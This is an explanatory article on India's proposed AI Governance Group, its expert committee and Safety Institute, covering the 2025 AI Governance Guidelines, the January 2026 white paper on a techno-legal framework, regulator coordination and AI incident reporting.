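# India's Proposed AI Governance Group and Its Expert Committee

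## Who governs AI in India and what a coordinating body can do

In 2025, a committee working for the Indian government proposed an AI Governance Group (AIGG) to coordinate policy on artificial intelligence (AI) across ministries and regulators. A second body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC), would brief it. The office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), the official who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science and technology, repeated the proposal in a white paper in January 2026. In April 2026, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) created both bodies in altered form. It named the coordinating body the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) and made the IT minister its chair instead of the PSA.

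India has no general AI law and no dedicated AI regulator. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which a committee under Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras wrote for MeitY, advised against a separate law at this stage because existing laws cover many of the risks. That may change, as the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced on 8 October 2026 that a consultation paper on AI regulation would appear within a month. The paper is late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). For now, authority over an AI system lies with whichever bodies administer the existing laws that apply to it, such as banking, data protection and consumer law.

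### Which bodies can make rules

A line ministry is a government department in charge of a subject, such as health, finance or agriculture. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) Rules, 1961* assign subjects to ministries. The President makes these rules under article 77(3) of the Constitution, and the government often amends them. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Government of India (Allocation of Business) Three Hundred and Forty Fifth Amendment* (2018) changed MeitY's entry, and by September 2024 the amendments had reached number 377.

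A ministry needs a statute that authorises it to make rules before it has power over companies or citizens, even on a subject assigned to it. MeitY, the lead (or "nodal") ministry for AI, relies mostly on the Information Technology Act of 2000. Under that Act, the government's cybersecurity unit, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), ordered organisations in 2022 to report security incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. The Guidelines treat both duties as covering AI systems in cloud platforms, financial technology or critical infrastructure.

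A sectoral regulator has legal powers over one industry. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI) regulates banks, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the stock markets. Both already apply rules to AI without an AI statute. The RBI's digital lending guidelines of 2022 require transparency, consent and accountability in automated decisions, and SEBI's cybersecurity framework covers trading algorithms. Some other authorities deal with one type of harm across all industries. The Central Consumer Protection Authority, for instance, can order corrective advertising or impose penalties over misleading claims about an AI product. The government has said it intends to keep this arrangement. Under the Guidelines, sectoral regulators "remain responsible for enforcement and oversight within their legal mandate", according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's press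 office.

The government established the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) in November 1999 to advise the prime minister and cabinet. In August 2018, it placed the office under the Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the cabinet. The post has prestige, and its first holder, the missile engineer A. P. J. Abdul Kalam, later became President of India. The roles listed in the office's *About Office of PSA* include formulating and coordinating large science missions that involve several ministries, but not making rules.

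NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, has no such power either, though the prime minister chairs it and the chief ministers of the states sit on its governing council. One of its founding objectives is to offer a platform for resolving "inter-sectoral and inter-departmental issues". So on paper, India already had a body to coordinate ministries before anyone proposed one for AI.

| Body | What it is | Can it make binding rules for firms? | Can it impose penalties? |
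|---|---|---|---|
| PSA's office | Science adviser to the prime minister and cabinet | No | No |
| NITI Aayog | Policy think tank | No | No |
| MeitY | Lead ministry for AI | Yes, where a statute authorises it | Rarely by itself; courts, boards or officers do so under the statute |
| Other line ministries | Departments with charge of a subject | Yes, where a statute authorises it | Depends on the statute |
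| Sectoral regulators such as the RBI and SEBI | Authorities over one industry | Yes, within their statutes | Yes, within their statutes |

The label "regulator" can be misleading, because what a body can compel depends on the law behind it. The Guidelines group the Indian Council of Medical Research with the RBI and SEBI as "sectoral regulators and bodies" and give all of them the same functions, including enforcement. But the Council is a research organisation, and its main contribution on AI is a set of ethical guidelines for medicine.

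### Why one system answers to several authorities

Suppose a bank's app uses an AI model to score people who apply for loans. The RBI's lending rules apply because the product is a loan. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act applies because the model runs on personal data, and the Data Protection Board investigates misuse of that data. If an intruder gets into the system, the bank must tell CERT-In within six hours. If the bank's advertisements exaggerate what the model can do, the consumer authority can also act.

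These demands can conflict. To check its model for bias, a lender needs details such as applicants' caste or religion, which data protection law encourages it not to collect. The January 2026 white paper acknowledges this conflict between fairness and data minimisation, according to a summary by the Independent Directors Databank (2026). The RBI could reasonably ask for more data while the Data Protection Board asks for less, and neither has authority over the other. The Guidelines base the case for coordination on AI's spread across sectors, the regulators' limited capacity, and the lack of a lead regulator for new technologies.

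### Coordinating, advising, regulating and enforcing

Official documents on AI often run four activities together.

Advising means giving an opinion that the recipient may ignore. The PSA's office and NITI Aayog do this, and so would the TPEC.

Coordinating means getting several authorities to act consistently. They share information, agree on who leads and try to settle conflicts before a company receives two incompatible instructions. A coordinator does not gain the powers of the bodies it brings together.

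Regulating means making rules that bind people outside the government, and enforcing means finding that someone broke a rule and ordering a remedy or penalty. The RBI does both for banks. In data protection, MeitY writes the rules under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, but the Data Protection Board investigates breaches.

In March 2024, the government issued an advisory that blurred the line between advice and regulation. It directed companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India. According to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), it demanded immediate compliance, which made it in effect a regulation. After sharp criticism, the government withdrew it and issued a milder one. An official suggested to Mohanty and Sahu that another agency had influenced the advisory and that it was not MeitY's idea. The official was anonymous,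 so the claim deserves some caution. If it is right, the episode was also a failure of coordination, because companies received an order that the lead ministry had not really wanted.

In the loan app case, the coordinating body's members could agree that lenders should tell applicants when a model has turned them down, but lenders would not have to do so until the RBI wrote the duty into its own rules. If the RBI disagreed, the body could try to persuade it or take the matter to the cabinet. The statutes behind the RBI and SEBI let the central government give those regulators directions in some circumstances, but a committee does not gain that power by having ministers or officials as members. The body could also ask for a change in the law, which only Parliament can make.

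Much of what goes wrong between regulators happens because none of them knows what the others are doing, or because each assumes another is handling the problem. A coordinating body that meets regularly can fix this without any legal power, but it helps much less when a powerful member disagrees.

### Statute, cabinet decision and office memorandum

How a government creates a body goes a long way to settling what the body can compel.

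Of the three routes, only a statute can give a national body power over private parties. Parliament passes an Act that creates the body, lists its powers and usually provides for appeals. SEBI, under the SEBI Act of 1992, and the Data Protection Board are examples. Ministers cannot abolish such a body by themselves. This route takes time. Parliament passed the data protection Act in August 2023, but the rules that would bring it into force were still pending when the Guidelines appeared in November 2025.

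A cabinet decision is faster, and it carries weight inside the government because the cabinet stands above the individual ministries. NITI Aayog was created this way, by a resolution that the Cabinet Secretariat (2015) published on 1 January 2015, with effect from the same day. Its thirteen objectives include fostering cooperation, providing advice and monitoring programmes, but none gives it the power to order a company to do anything. A later cabinet can also abolish a body created this way. The same resolution replaced the one of March 1950 that set up the Planning Commission, NITI Aayog's predecessor. The Planning Commission had lasted nearly 65 years and strongly influenced India's economic policy without a statute, so a body can be influential without one, but it depends on the continuing interest of whoever is in power.

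An office memorandum ranks lowest of the three. Indian ministries use it to write to one another and to their own staff. In a typical one, dated 19 November 2020, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2020) reported that it was now responsible for online films and online news. The Cabinet Secretariat had made that change ten days earlier, through a formal notification amending the Allocation of Business Rules.

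A ministry can also use a memorandum to set up a committee, name its members and give it terms of reference, or a list of tasks. The ministry's own officials then have to cooperate. Other ministries take part because their ministers agree to or because the chair is hard to refuse. Statutory regulators are even freer to stay out, and private companies have no obligation to the committee. The issuing ministry can change the arrangement at any time with another memorandum. This is useful while the committee's purpose is still being worked out, but it becomes a weakness when the committee has to tell a ministry something unwelcome.

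### The techno-legal approach

Indian policy on AI relies heavily on what officials call the techno-legal approach, which builds legal requirements into a system's technical design so that the system helps enforce them. "We have to bring a techno-legal solution," Vaishnaw said in October 2026, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), after arguing that legislation alone cannot govern AI. The standard Indian example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), a system for sharing data by permission that began in finance. A loan applicant, for instance, may want the lender to see a year of bank statements. The applicant consents electronically, and software turns the consent into a token, a digital record of which data the lender may have, for what purpose and for how long. The applicant's bank checks the token before releasing any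 data. A request without a valid token fails, whereas an ordinary consent rule depends on someone noticing a violation afterwards. Each exchange also leaves a trail that an auditor can follow.

The method has limits, which the Guidelines acknowledge. In a version of DEPA for training AI models, the privacy tools can make the model perform worse on some benchmarks. The tokens also govern what data goes into a model but have little bearing on what the model does after training. A token could show that the bank in the earlier example had permission to use an applicant's data, but not that the bank's model treated that applicant fairly.

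The approach still requires coordination. People have to decide what the software should enforce. A token that banks accept is also of limited use to a borrower whose other records are held by insurers or hospitals, which fall under different authorities, so somebody has to get those authorities to agree on a common format.

### Five questions for comparing coordinating bodies

India's bodies have counterparts in the European Union, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the same five questions apply to all of them.

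1. Who chairs the body? A minister can commit a ministry that has rule-making powers, while a scientific adviser has to rely on persuasion and on access to the prime minister. On the other hand, a minister who also promotes the AI industry has a stake in the outcome.
2. What is its legal basis: a statute, a cabinet decision, or something lighter such as an office memorandum?
3. What can it order, and whom? Some bodies can require information from ministries or binding action from companies. Others can only recommend.
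4. Do regulators have seats? If they stay outside, the body makes plans for institutions that took no part in the discussion. If they come in, they may have to guard their independence from the ministers across the table.
5. How does the body choose its experts? It matters who appoints them, whether they must disclose their ties to industry, and whether they can publish advice that the chair does not like.

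## The design in the 2025 draft report and Guidelines

### From an advisory group to the Guidelines

Both bodies go back to an advisory group that the PSA chaired. According to the government portal IndiaAI, the government set it up in 2023, with members from the relevant ministries, to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". A subcommittee under Ravindran did the detailed work. USISPF's *Brifer on MeitYs Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from a US-India business forum, dates the advisory group to 9 November 2023, while the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, gives that date for the subcommittee. According to Mohanty and Sahu, MeitY convened the subcommittee, which reported to the PSA. Both offices were therefore involved in the design from the start.

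The subcommittee had a draft by November 2024, and MeitY published it in the first week of January 2025. In *Govt panel for an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation*, Mishra cites unnamed sources who said that a committee with members from several ministries had recommended, in a report to the government, an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation, with a role for every ministry.

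MeitY extended the deadline for comments on the draft from 27 January to 27 February. It received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. In July 2025, MeitY appointed a drafting committee, again under Ravindran, to review them and write the final text. Two other members of the subcommittee, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma, also joined it. Eight of the eleven committee members had posts, advisory roles or fellowships at MeitY, the telecommunications department, NITI Aayog or the IndiaAI Mission, the government's main AI programme. None of the eleven came from a sectoral regulator, although much of what they had to design was a way of working with regulators. MeitY released the Guidelines on 5 November 2025, with a preface by the PSA, Ajay Kumar Sood.

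### The January 2025 draft and what changed

The subcommittee wanted MeitY and the PSA to establish an "empowered mechanism", which it called an Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group. The fullest account is in Storyboard18's *Govt panel report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The committee would be permanent, meet regularly, and include officials, regulators and "non-official" members such as industry experts and academics. It would coordinate existing efforts, issue joint guidance, strengthen laws and promote self-regulation. It would also try to learn about AI systems whose private developers do not currently deal with any regulator.

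A Technical Secretariat inside MeitY would support the committee. Its staff would be industry experts and officials on loan from other departments. The secretariat would first map who develops and uses AI in India. It would also run a database of AI incidents, persuade companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency, and examine which risks technical measures could reduce. The subcommittee advised against giving either body a statutory basis at that stage. According to the Centre for Internet & Society's summary, it thought this would need much more analysis of gaps, requirements and unintended outcomes.

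Ravindran's drafting committee kept the two-tier structure but changed most of its parts.

| | Draft, January 2025 | Guidelines, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating body | Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee or Governance Group | AIGG |
| Its members | Officials, regulators, industry experts, academics | Government agencies, regulators, government advisory bodies |
| Support | Technical Secretariat inside MeitY | TPEC for advice, IndiaAI Safety Institute for technical work |
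| Operator of the incident database | Technical Secretariat | Not named |
| Legal form | Not statutory for now | Not specified |
| Leading principle | Minimise the risk of harm | Prefer responsible innovation to cautionary restraint, other things being equal |

The most important change is in membership. The draft would have allowed academics and industry experts to sit on the coordinating body, whereas the Guidelines give seats on the AIGG only to public institutions and have outsiders advise through the TPEC. This makes it easier for the AIGG to discuss national security or unfinished legislation, and it keeps companies out of the meetings where officials settle policy on them. But it also means that nobody on the AIGG is free to criticise the government in public.

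The coordinating body also lost its secretariat, whose staff would have worked full time, unlike a committee of experts that meets to give advice. The drafting committee suggested a dedicated secretariat for the Safety Institute but not for the AIGG, so it is unclear who would prepare the AIGG's papers or follow up on ministries' commitments.

### The AI Governance Group

The drafting committee described the AIGG as a "small, permanent and effective inter-agency body" that would develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance. It suggested five functions:

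1. Coordinate policy across ministries, departments and sectoral regulators, and oversee issues that cut across sectors.
2. Review existing mechanisms and issue guidelines to ensure that companies are held accountable for complying with Indian law.
3. Oversee national initiatives on AI governance in the public and private sectors.
4. Promote responsible innovation and the beneficial use of AI in key sectors.
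5. Study emerging risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws.

The fourth function can conflict with the second and fifth. For example, a body that has spent a year promoting AI in hospitals may be slow to conclude that hospital AI needs stricter rules. Many governments give both jobs to one body, and the committee regarded innovation and risk mitigation as complementary, but the Guidelines contain no procedure for cases where the two conflict.

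The committee's suggested membership, which it called illustrative and subject to periodic review, has the PSA as chair. Five government agencies would send representatives: MeitY, the Ministry of Home Affairs, the Ministry of External Affairs, the Department of Science and Technology, and the Department of Telecommunications. NITI Aayog and the PSA's office would attend as advisory bodies. The regulators include the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India, the Competition Commission of India and the Data Protection Board. The list also includes "sectoral regulators and bodies such as" the RBI, SEBI, the Indian Council of Medical Research and the University Grants Commission, which oversees universities.

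That makes fourteen institutions, not counting the "etc." at the end of the list, which is a lot for a small body. The list includes the RBI but not the finance ministry, though the Guidelines make the two jointly responsible for AI in finance. It also omits the health, education and agriculture ministries, which the same document puts in charge of AI in their fields. The Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat are missing too, though Mohanty and Sahu had expected both to be highly influential in AI policy because they work across agencies. A scientific adviser chairing the group would probably have needed the backing of at least one of these two offices to move a reluctant ministry.

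The Guidelines are also vague about who should create the AIGG. They assign the TPEC to MeitY but say only that the AIGG "should be set up".

### The expert committee and the Safety Institute

The TPEC would be a small group with experience in five suggested fields:

- research and development in frontier technologies
- engineering, machine learning and data science
- law and public policy on emerging technologies
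- public administration, including current and former officials
- national security, including law enforcement

The expert committee would brief the AIGG on new AI capabilities, potential risks and regulatory gaps, global policy developments, and India's AI diplomacy.

Because serving officials qualify, the TPEC need not be independent of the government, and MeitY could fill much of it with its own staff. The fields do not include consumer protection, labour or the study of discrimination, although the committee elsewhere listed discrimination among the main risks of AI and singled out children and women as needing protection. The committee did not suggest how many members the TPEC should have, how long they should serve, or whether they should declare interests or publish their advice.

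The IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up under the IndiaAI Mission, would supply the technical evidence. The drafting committee wanted it to test AI systems for risks and to work with regulators on draft standards, evaluation metrics and testing frameworks. It would forecast AI's effects on privacy, online safety, labour and competition. It would also train officials, distribute tools for tasks such as testing models for bias, advise companies on voluntary safeguards, and work with private partners to help develop tools for law enforcement. It would represent India in the international network of AI safety institutes. The committee suggested a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office works with outside institutions.

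The institute would send risk assessments, policy recommendations and updates on companies' compliance to the TPEC and the AIGG. If its tests showed that several medical chatbots gave dangerous advice in Tamil but not in English, the institute could report the result, the TPEC could explain to the AIGG how serious it was and which laws applied, and the AIGG could ask the health authorities to act. However, the suggested tasks overlap, since all three bodies are supposed to look into emerging risks and regulatory gaps. The institute may also send its findings straight to the AIGG, which leaves the TPEC's role in this process uncertain.

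The incident database has a similar problem. The committee wanted a central system that could query smaller databases run by regulators or other authorised bodies, with protection for organisations that report their own failures. It dropped the draft's proposal that the secretariat operate the system and did not name another operator.

### Why the committee chose coordination

The committee started from the view that India should govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Existing laws cover many harmful uses. Using a deepfake to impersonate someone can breach the Information Technology Act and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code. Training a model on personal data without consent falls under the data protection Act. The committee left enforcement to the bodies that administer such laws, but those bodies needed a way to coordinate.

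Opinion in India was already close to this position. Mohanty and Sahu held seventeen interviews and many other discussions in 2024 and found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that the country did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. The people they consulted disagreed about how far existing laws reach and whether self-regulation works. Mohanty later sat on the drafting committee.

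The committee found gaps in the law. India bans tests that reveal the sex of a foetus, because some parents use them to abort girls. An AI model that analyses radiology images could also reveal the sex, and the committee wanted a review of whether the ban covers this. The Information Technology Act defines an "intermediary", a service that handles other people's content, broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but it is unclear how the definition applies to a system that writes the content itself. Intermediaries' legal immunity probably does not extend to many such systems. The committee recommended that bodies such as the AIGG examine such questions in detail, and it left room for new laws in the long term.

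This reasoning depends on regulators enforcing the law. The committee acknowledged this, writing that existing laws work only with "predictable and timely enforcement". Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, complained that the committee offered little on enforcement beyond telling regulators to be vigilant. The complaint is fair of the institutional chapter. The AIGG could tell two regulators that their work overlapped, but it could not give either of them more inspectors. Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, had pointed out in January that the government had not yet set up the Data Protection Board, one of the bodies the committee later gave a seat.

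### Objections and replies

Few critics of the January draft opposed coordination itself. The Internet Governance Project's *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025) backed the coordinating committee in principle. Sridhar called it a good start if regulators such as the RBI had seats, which the drafting committee did give them.

The Technical Secretariat drew more suspicion, because MeitY would house it and industry would supply some of its experts. Dadhich, Piotti and colleagues (2025), in *Comments Submitted on the 'Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development'*, feared regulatory capture, in which an authority comes to serve the companies it should supervise, and proposed an independent oversight body. The Centre for Internet & Society shared this fear and suggested capping the share of industry representatives, fully disclosing experts' affiliations, and giving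 places to civil society. It also doubted that coordination within the government would be enough to manage the risks of AI. The final design dropped the secretariat but did not apply these safeguards to the TPEC, which raises the same concern about capture.

Critics raised different objections to the incident database. The Internet Governance Project advised MeitY to use existing foreign databases. The Centre for Internet & Society objected that such a database records harm only after it happens, and asked for risk assessments before deployment. The drafting committee borrowed its definition of an AI incident from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but kept the plan for a national database, arguing that India needs evidence of harm in its own conditions. That answer to the first objection is reasonable, because foreign databases probably miss many failures that only the local-language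 press reports. The committee answered the second by proposing a risk assessment framework specific to India, which had not yet been written.

After November, commentators focused on what the new bodies could do. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the move to build state capacity. But in The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, it objected that the bodies had no independent statutory mandate, no guaranteed resources and no clear power to halt a harmful deployment, especially one by the state. It added that civil society and affected communities had no assured representation. The text supports these points. The group also claimed that all the bodies would sit within MeitY's administrative orbit, which is right for the TPEC and the Safety Institute but less certain for the AIGG, which the PSA was to chair. Mint's editorial *Pragmatism marks our move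 to keep AI in line* (2025) was friendlier, calling the Guidelines a pragmatic step whose results would show whether India needs an AI bill.

The replies from the government's side were mostly about regulation in general. Ravindran said the committee had avoided the word "regulation" because it did not want to produce "something that throttles AI adoption in India", according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, described a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation", but said the government would act quickly if a law became urgent. The government said it preferred to use existing laws "rather than rush into new legislation", according to a summary on Creative First. Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, said the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk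 systems and take a proportionate approach based on risk and evidence.

Prasada's statement needs a qualification because the Guidelines are not binding, so they can neither allow nor forbid a deployment. None of these replies addressed the narrower questions of who would sit on the TPEC or how the public would learn what it had advised.

### What a "decision-making body" could decide

The Guidelines call the AIGG a "decision-making body" in one place and a "policy making body" in another, and elsewhere give it the job of coordination. They do not mention any power to bind a regulator.

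The other chapters suggest a modest role for the AIGG. The committee described enforcement strategy as the "prerogative of sectoral regulators" and left each regulator or agency to choose between an industry code, an advisory and a binding rule. If regulators keep those choices, the AIGG is left to decide the government's own position: which risks to study first, which amendments to propose and what India should say at a summit. Ministries may well follow those decisions, but a regulator that disagreed could carry on as before.

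The text describes the AIGG's role on deepfakes in two ways. In the body of the chapter, the AIGG reviews the rules on authenticating content and makes recommendations to agencies such as MeitY. In the list of recommendations at the end of the chapter, the AIGG issues "appropriate guidelines" itself, though these, like its recommendations to agencies, would not bind companies.

The draft's "joint guidance" might have worked better here. If the RBI and the Data Protection Board jointly issued guidance on loan models, a bank would have good reason to follow it, because each regulator could apply it in its own enforcement. A bank would have less reason to follow guidance from the AIGG alone. Giving regulators seats in the group was therefore the design's best means of influencing them. But the body that MeitY created in April 2026 left out the sectoral regulators, according to IAPP's *Notes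 from the Asia-Pacific region*.

The committee could have strengthened the AIGG without a statute by asking regulators to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, or by setting out how a dispute would reach the cabinet. It suggested neither measure, and it did not suggest a voting rule.

When the Guidelines appeared, government bodies were already working on two issues without the AIGG. The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade had set up a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. Ravindran's committee said it preferred an exception that would let developers train models on copyrighted works, then waited for the department's recommendations. The department was not on the suggested list of AIGG members. MeitY, meanwhile, was consulting the public on an amendment to its IT rules that would require labels on AI-generated content on social media. The AIGG was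 supposed to review that subject, but even if it had existed and preferred another approach, MeitY would still have written the rule.

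## What the January 2026 white paper proposes

Eleven weeks after the Guidelines appeared, the PSA's office published its white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*. The paper keeps the institutions that Ravindran's committee had suggested and adds a much fuller account of the techno-legal approach, with controls for each stage of an AI system's life cycle.

### An explanatory document

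The office released the paper on 23 January 2026 as the second in a series on "Emerging Policy Priorities for India's AI Ecosystem". In the first, from December 2025, it urged the government to treat AI infrastructure as a shared national resource. According to Asia Insurance Post, an official statement called the papers "explanatory knowledge documents" meant to support informed deliberation. The paper is not binding, and MeitY did not have to build anything it describes. The law firm AMLEGALS nevertheless expects the paper to influence sectoral rules and public procurement. Procurement looks like the quicker route, since a ministry buying an AI system can write the controls into the contract without waiting for a regulator.

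The office had made similar arguments before. According to its magazine, *Vigyan Dhara*, it had prepared a concept note, "AI Regulation in India", which recommended a whole-of-government strategy and a techno-legal framework for data. The office also had an interest in the outcome because its head would chair the AIGG, although Ravindran's committee had already suggested this arrangement.

The office advised the government not to pass a standalone AI law for now and to close gaps through sector-specific guidelines and targeted amendments, according to *Top Scientific Advisor Urges Govt To Build A National AI Risk Registry* (2026), Askwiki's repost of an article from the business site Inc42. In July 2026, however, Krishnan said the government would begin drafting AI regulation, IAPP reported.

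### What the office thinks is wrong

The office wants the AIGG to address "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes", according to a report by the news agency ANI in New Kerala, *India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety* (2026). According to the Independent Directors Databank's summary, the office complains that India's existing laws, sectoral rules and voluntary standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for managing AI within an organisation, do not cover an AI system all the way from data collection to use.

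Besides fragmentation, the office sees late enforcement as a problem, according to DT Next's *Flagging governance risks*. The authorities usually invoke the provisions on impersonation, obscenity and defamation after someone has suffered harm. By then the system may be very hard to repair. If a developer trains a model on biased or unlawfully collected data, every hospital, bank or welfare office that builds on the model inherits the flaw.

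The office is also concerned that small companies, startups and public agencies often lack the people and tools to audit an AI system or monitor it while it runs.

A coordinating group can help reduce fragmentation, but it cannot provide a district hospital with an auditor or catch a flaw before training begins. The office relies on the techno-legal approach for those problems, hoping that automated checks will work earlier than a court and cost less than an inspector.

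### What it asks of the AIGG, the TPEC and the Safety Institute

The PSA would chair the AIGG, which would coordinate ministries, regulators and advisory bodies, much as in the Guidelines. The office is more specific about the intended result, which is uniform standards for "responsible AI regulations and guidelines". These could be common principles, which regulators can accept without changing much, or common technical specifications, such as one format for audit logs or one test for bias. Common specifications would save companies money, but they would require some regulators to give up rules they have already written.

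The TPEC would sit in MeitY and advise the AIGG on matters of national importance, including new AI capabilities and policy developments abroad. Its members would bring expertise in law, public policy, machine learning, AI safety, cybersecurity and public administration. The office proposed one committee covering all these fields, although AMLEGALS writes of "expert committees" in the plural. A practical advantage of a single committee is that a lawyer who thinks a logging requirement is essential can immediately ask an engineer whether it is feasible.

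Ravindran's committee had listed national security and law enforcement among the TPEC's fields. Press accounts of the white paper mention cybersecurity and AI safety instead, though Khan Global Studies, an exam-coaching company, makes clear in its summary of the paper that the list is not exhaustive.

The IndiaAI Safety Institute would be the main centre for "evaluating, testing, and ensuring the safety of AI systems deployed across sectors". It would develop tools for authenticating content, detecting bias and improving cybersecurity, and its risk reports and compliance reviews would inform policy. Khan Global Studies adds that the institute would certify systems, but ANI's more detailed report does not mention certification. Certification would go considerably further than testing, because a company can ignore an unfavourable test result but a hospital might refuse to buy a system without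 a certificate. Until the government assigns certification to the institute in a formal document, it is safer to assume that the institute would only test and advise.

### The AI incident database

According to Askwiki, the office wants a national database of cases in which AI systems behave unsafely, give biased results, suffer security breaches or are misused. Public bodies, companies, researchers and civil society organisations would submit reports. The design would draw on foreign examples such as the OECD's AI incident monitor, with categories adapted to India.

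The categories determine which patterns an analyst can find. Suppose speech-recognition systems at three banks repeatedly misunderstand callers with a Bhojpuri accent. If the database files these cases under "customer service", analysts may not notice the connection. A category for failures by language or accent would show the pattern, and the RBI could then audit voice systems at other banks. The office expects the database to support such audits, targeted action by regulators, and revisions to the technical controls.

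Reports on the white paper do not specify who would run the database, whether anyone would have to report to it, or how much the public would see. Without a duty to report, a company that discloses its failures may look worse than a rival that does not. AMLEGALS compares the database with aviation safety reporting. The comparison is generous because aviation authorities can require airlines to report accidents.

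*AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), published a month before the Guidelines, had already set out a more developed design. It has the same arrangement of a national database that can query smaller ones, and it proposes that an independent ombudsman oversee the database. Developers and deployers of high-risk public systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Citizens could also report incidents, and software would collect further cases from news articles and legal documents. The ombudsman would enforce deadlines for reporting, verification and publication. Regulators could then fine those responsible or take a system out of service.

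Raju and Ravindran also suggested a public register of the AI systems the government uses. Their design resolves most of the questions the white paper leaves open, but it would probably need legislation, because an ombudsman cannot compel companies to report without legal power. That may explain why neither the Guidelines nor the white paper adopted it.

Any national database would also have to fit with other reporting schemes. Companies already report cyber incidents to CERT-In. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes government work on guidelines for reporting AI incidents in telecommunications, power and other critical infrastructure, which also involve a central database. A telecom operator whose AI system failed after a cyberattack could have to file three reports on one event. The AIGG would be well placed to get the agencies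 to accept a single form.

### Voluntary commitments

The office encourages companies to publish transparency reports, test their systems for fairness and robustness, review security, and carry out red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Companies that do this well would receive financial, technical and regulatory incentives. ANI's report does not give the size of the incentives or name who would award them.

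The accounts differ on how voluntary the proposed measures are. Inc42's article, as Askwiki reproduces it, mentions mandatory disclosures and compulsory audits, while ANI describes voluntary commitments and self-regulation. Khan Global Studies' summary could reconcile the two, since it says the voluntary steps let organisations get used to compliance procedures "before requirements become mandatory". On that reading, the office sees self-regulation as preparation for mandatory rules. But it did not set a date or a test for ending the voluntary phase, and a company that expects that phase to last has little reason to hurry.

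Stricter duties would apply to larger or riskier systems. The law firm AMLEGALS describes a high-risk class for systems that can affect life, liberty, health or access to justice, with assessments before release and audits afterwards. Other summaries report only that controls should grow with scale and potential harm, so the high-risk class may be the firm's elaboration.

### What is old, what is new and what is missing

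Most of the institutional plan comes from the Guidelines: the PSA as chair, one expert committee in MeitY, the Safety Institute, an incident database, voluntary commitments and a preference for existing law. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau credited the new institutions to the Guidelines.

The additions are mainly technical. The office divides an AI system's life into five stages, proposes controls for each, and names uniform standards as an aim of coordination. It also proposes limits on mass withdrawal of data from trained models.

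None of the journalists, lawyers and exam coaches who summarised the paper mentions a budget for the AIGG, a secretariat to prepare its meetings, a voting rule, a commitment to publish the TPEC's advice, or a procedure for disputes between regulators. The Guidelines had left most of the same gaps. They matter more once the AIGG has to agree on standards, because regulators can accept the same general principle while still disagreeing about details that a technical standard must specify. For example, the RBI might want lenders to keep consent records for ten years so that it can investigate old loans, while the Data Protection Board might want them deleted much sooner. A common standard would have to set one period, or at least a rule for choosing between the two. If the AIGG could not agree, each regulator would keep its own rule and lenders would still face both.

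### One proof of consent through five stages

The office's five stages are, in order, data collection, "data-in-use protection", model training and assessment, "safe AI inference" and "trusted agents" (Werner, 2026, *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design*). Proof of consent is an example of what a uniform standard could do at each stage. Suppose a lender wants to train a credit model on its borrowers' bank records, using DEPA's consent tokens. The office favours DEPA, but the details below only illustrate how a standard might work.

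At data collection, a standard would define the fields of the borrower's token so that every institution reads them the same way. The most important field is probably the purpose. A borrower may be willing to let a lender use her records to decide on her loan but not to train a model, so the standard would need separate codes for the two purposes.

Data-in-use protection requires a computer to process records without exposing them to its operators. One method is a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect. Under the standard, the sealed area would decrypt a record only after checking that its token allowed training. The office also promotes homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so an outsider can learn little about any one person. AMLEGALS's *Top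 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”* lists both techniques.

During training and assessment, the developer would keep a log linking each training run to its tokens. An auditor could then confirm that the developer had used no record without permission.

If the borrower changes her mind, cancelling the token stops future use of her records, but they have already changed the model's parameters. Deleting the original file does not undo this (SCC Online, 2026). The developer can retrain the model without her data, which is expensive, or try machine unlearning, a set of techniques for removing the influence of particular data from a finished model. SCC Online proposes combining unlearning with zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The developer could then prove that her record was absent from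 the data used to train or retrain the model without revealing other people's records.

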